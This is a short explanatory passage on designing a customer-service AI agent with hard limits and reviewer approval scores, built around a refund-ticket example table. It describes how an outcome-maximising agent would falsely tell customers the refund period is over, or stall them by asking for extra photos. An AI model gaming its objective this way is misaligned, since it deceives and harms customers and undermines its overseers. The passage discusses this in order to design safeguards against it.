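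| Action | Within the limits? | Reviewer's approval | Chance the ticket stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely say that the refund period is over | No | 0.1 | 95% |
| Ask for a third photograph | Yes | 0.2 | 92% |
| Send a replacement | Yes | 0.9 | 88% |
| Refund the price | Yes | 0.9 | 84% |

An agent that maximises closed tickets lies to the customer. If it is barred from making false statements, it asks for another photograph, because many customers give up at that point. If it must also choose an action with an approval score of at least 0.7, it sends a replacement. The agent still uses the result to choose between the replacement and the refund, but a good result can't make up for a false statement or an action that scores below 0.7.

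The list of approved actions should be short. If 1 in 100 approved actions is harmful, a list of five has about a 5% chance of containing a harmful one, and a list of 100 has about a 63% chance. The agent picks the action with the best predicted result, which may well be one the reviewer approved by mistake.

The shop can also use results to check its reviewers. It could follow up with a random sample of customers, and if replacement kettles often broke too, it could tell reviewers to prefer refunds for that model. It should change this guidance only occasionally and for reasons that people understand. If it adjusted the approvals after every batch to match the results, the approvals would gradually become a reward for results again, and the multi-step tricks could return.
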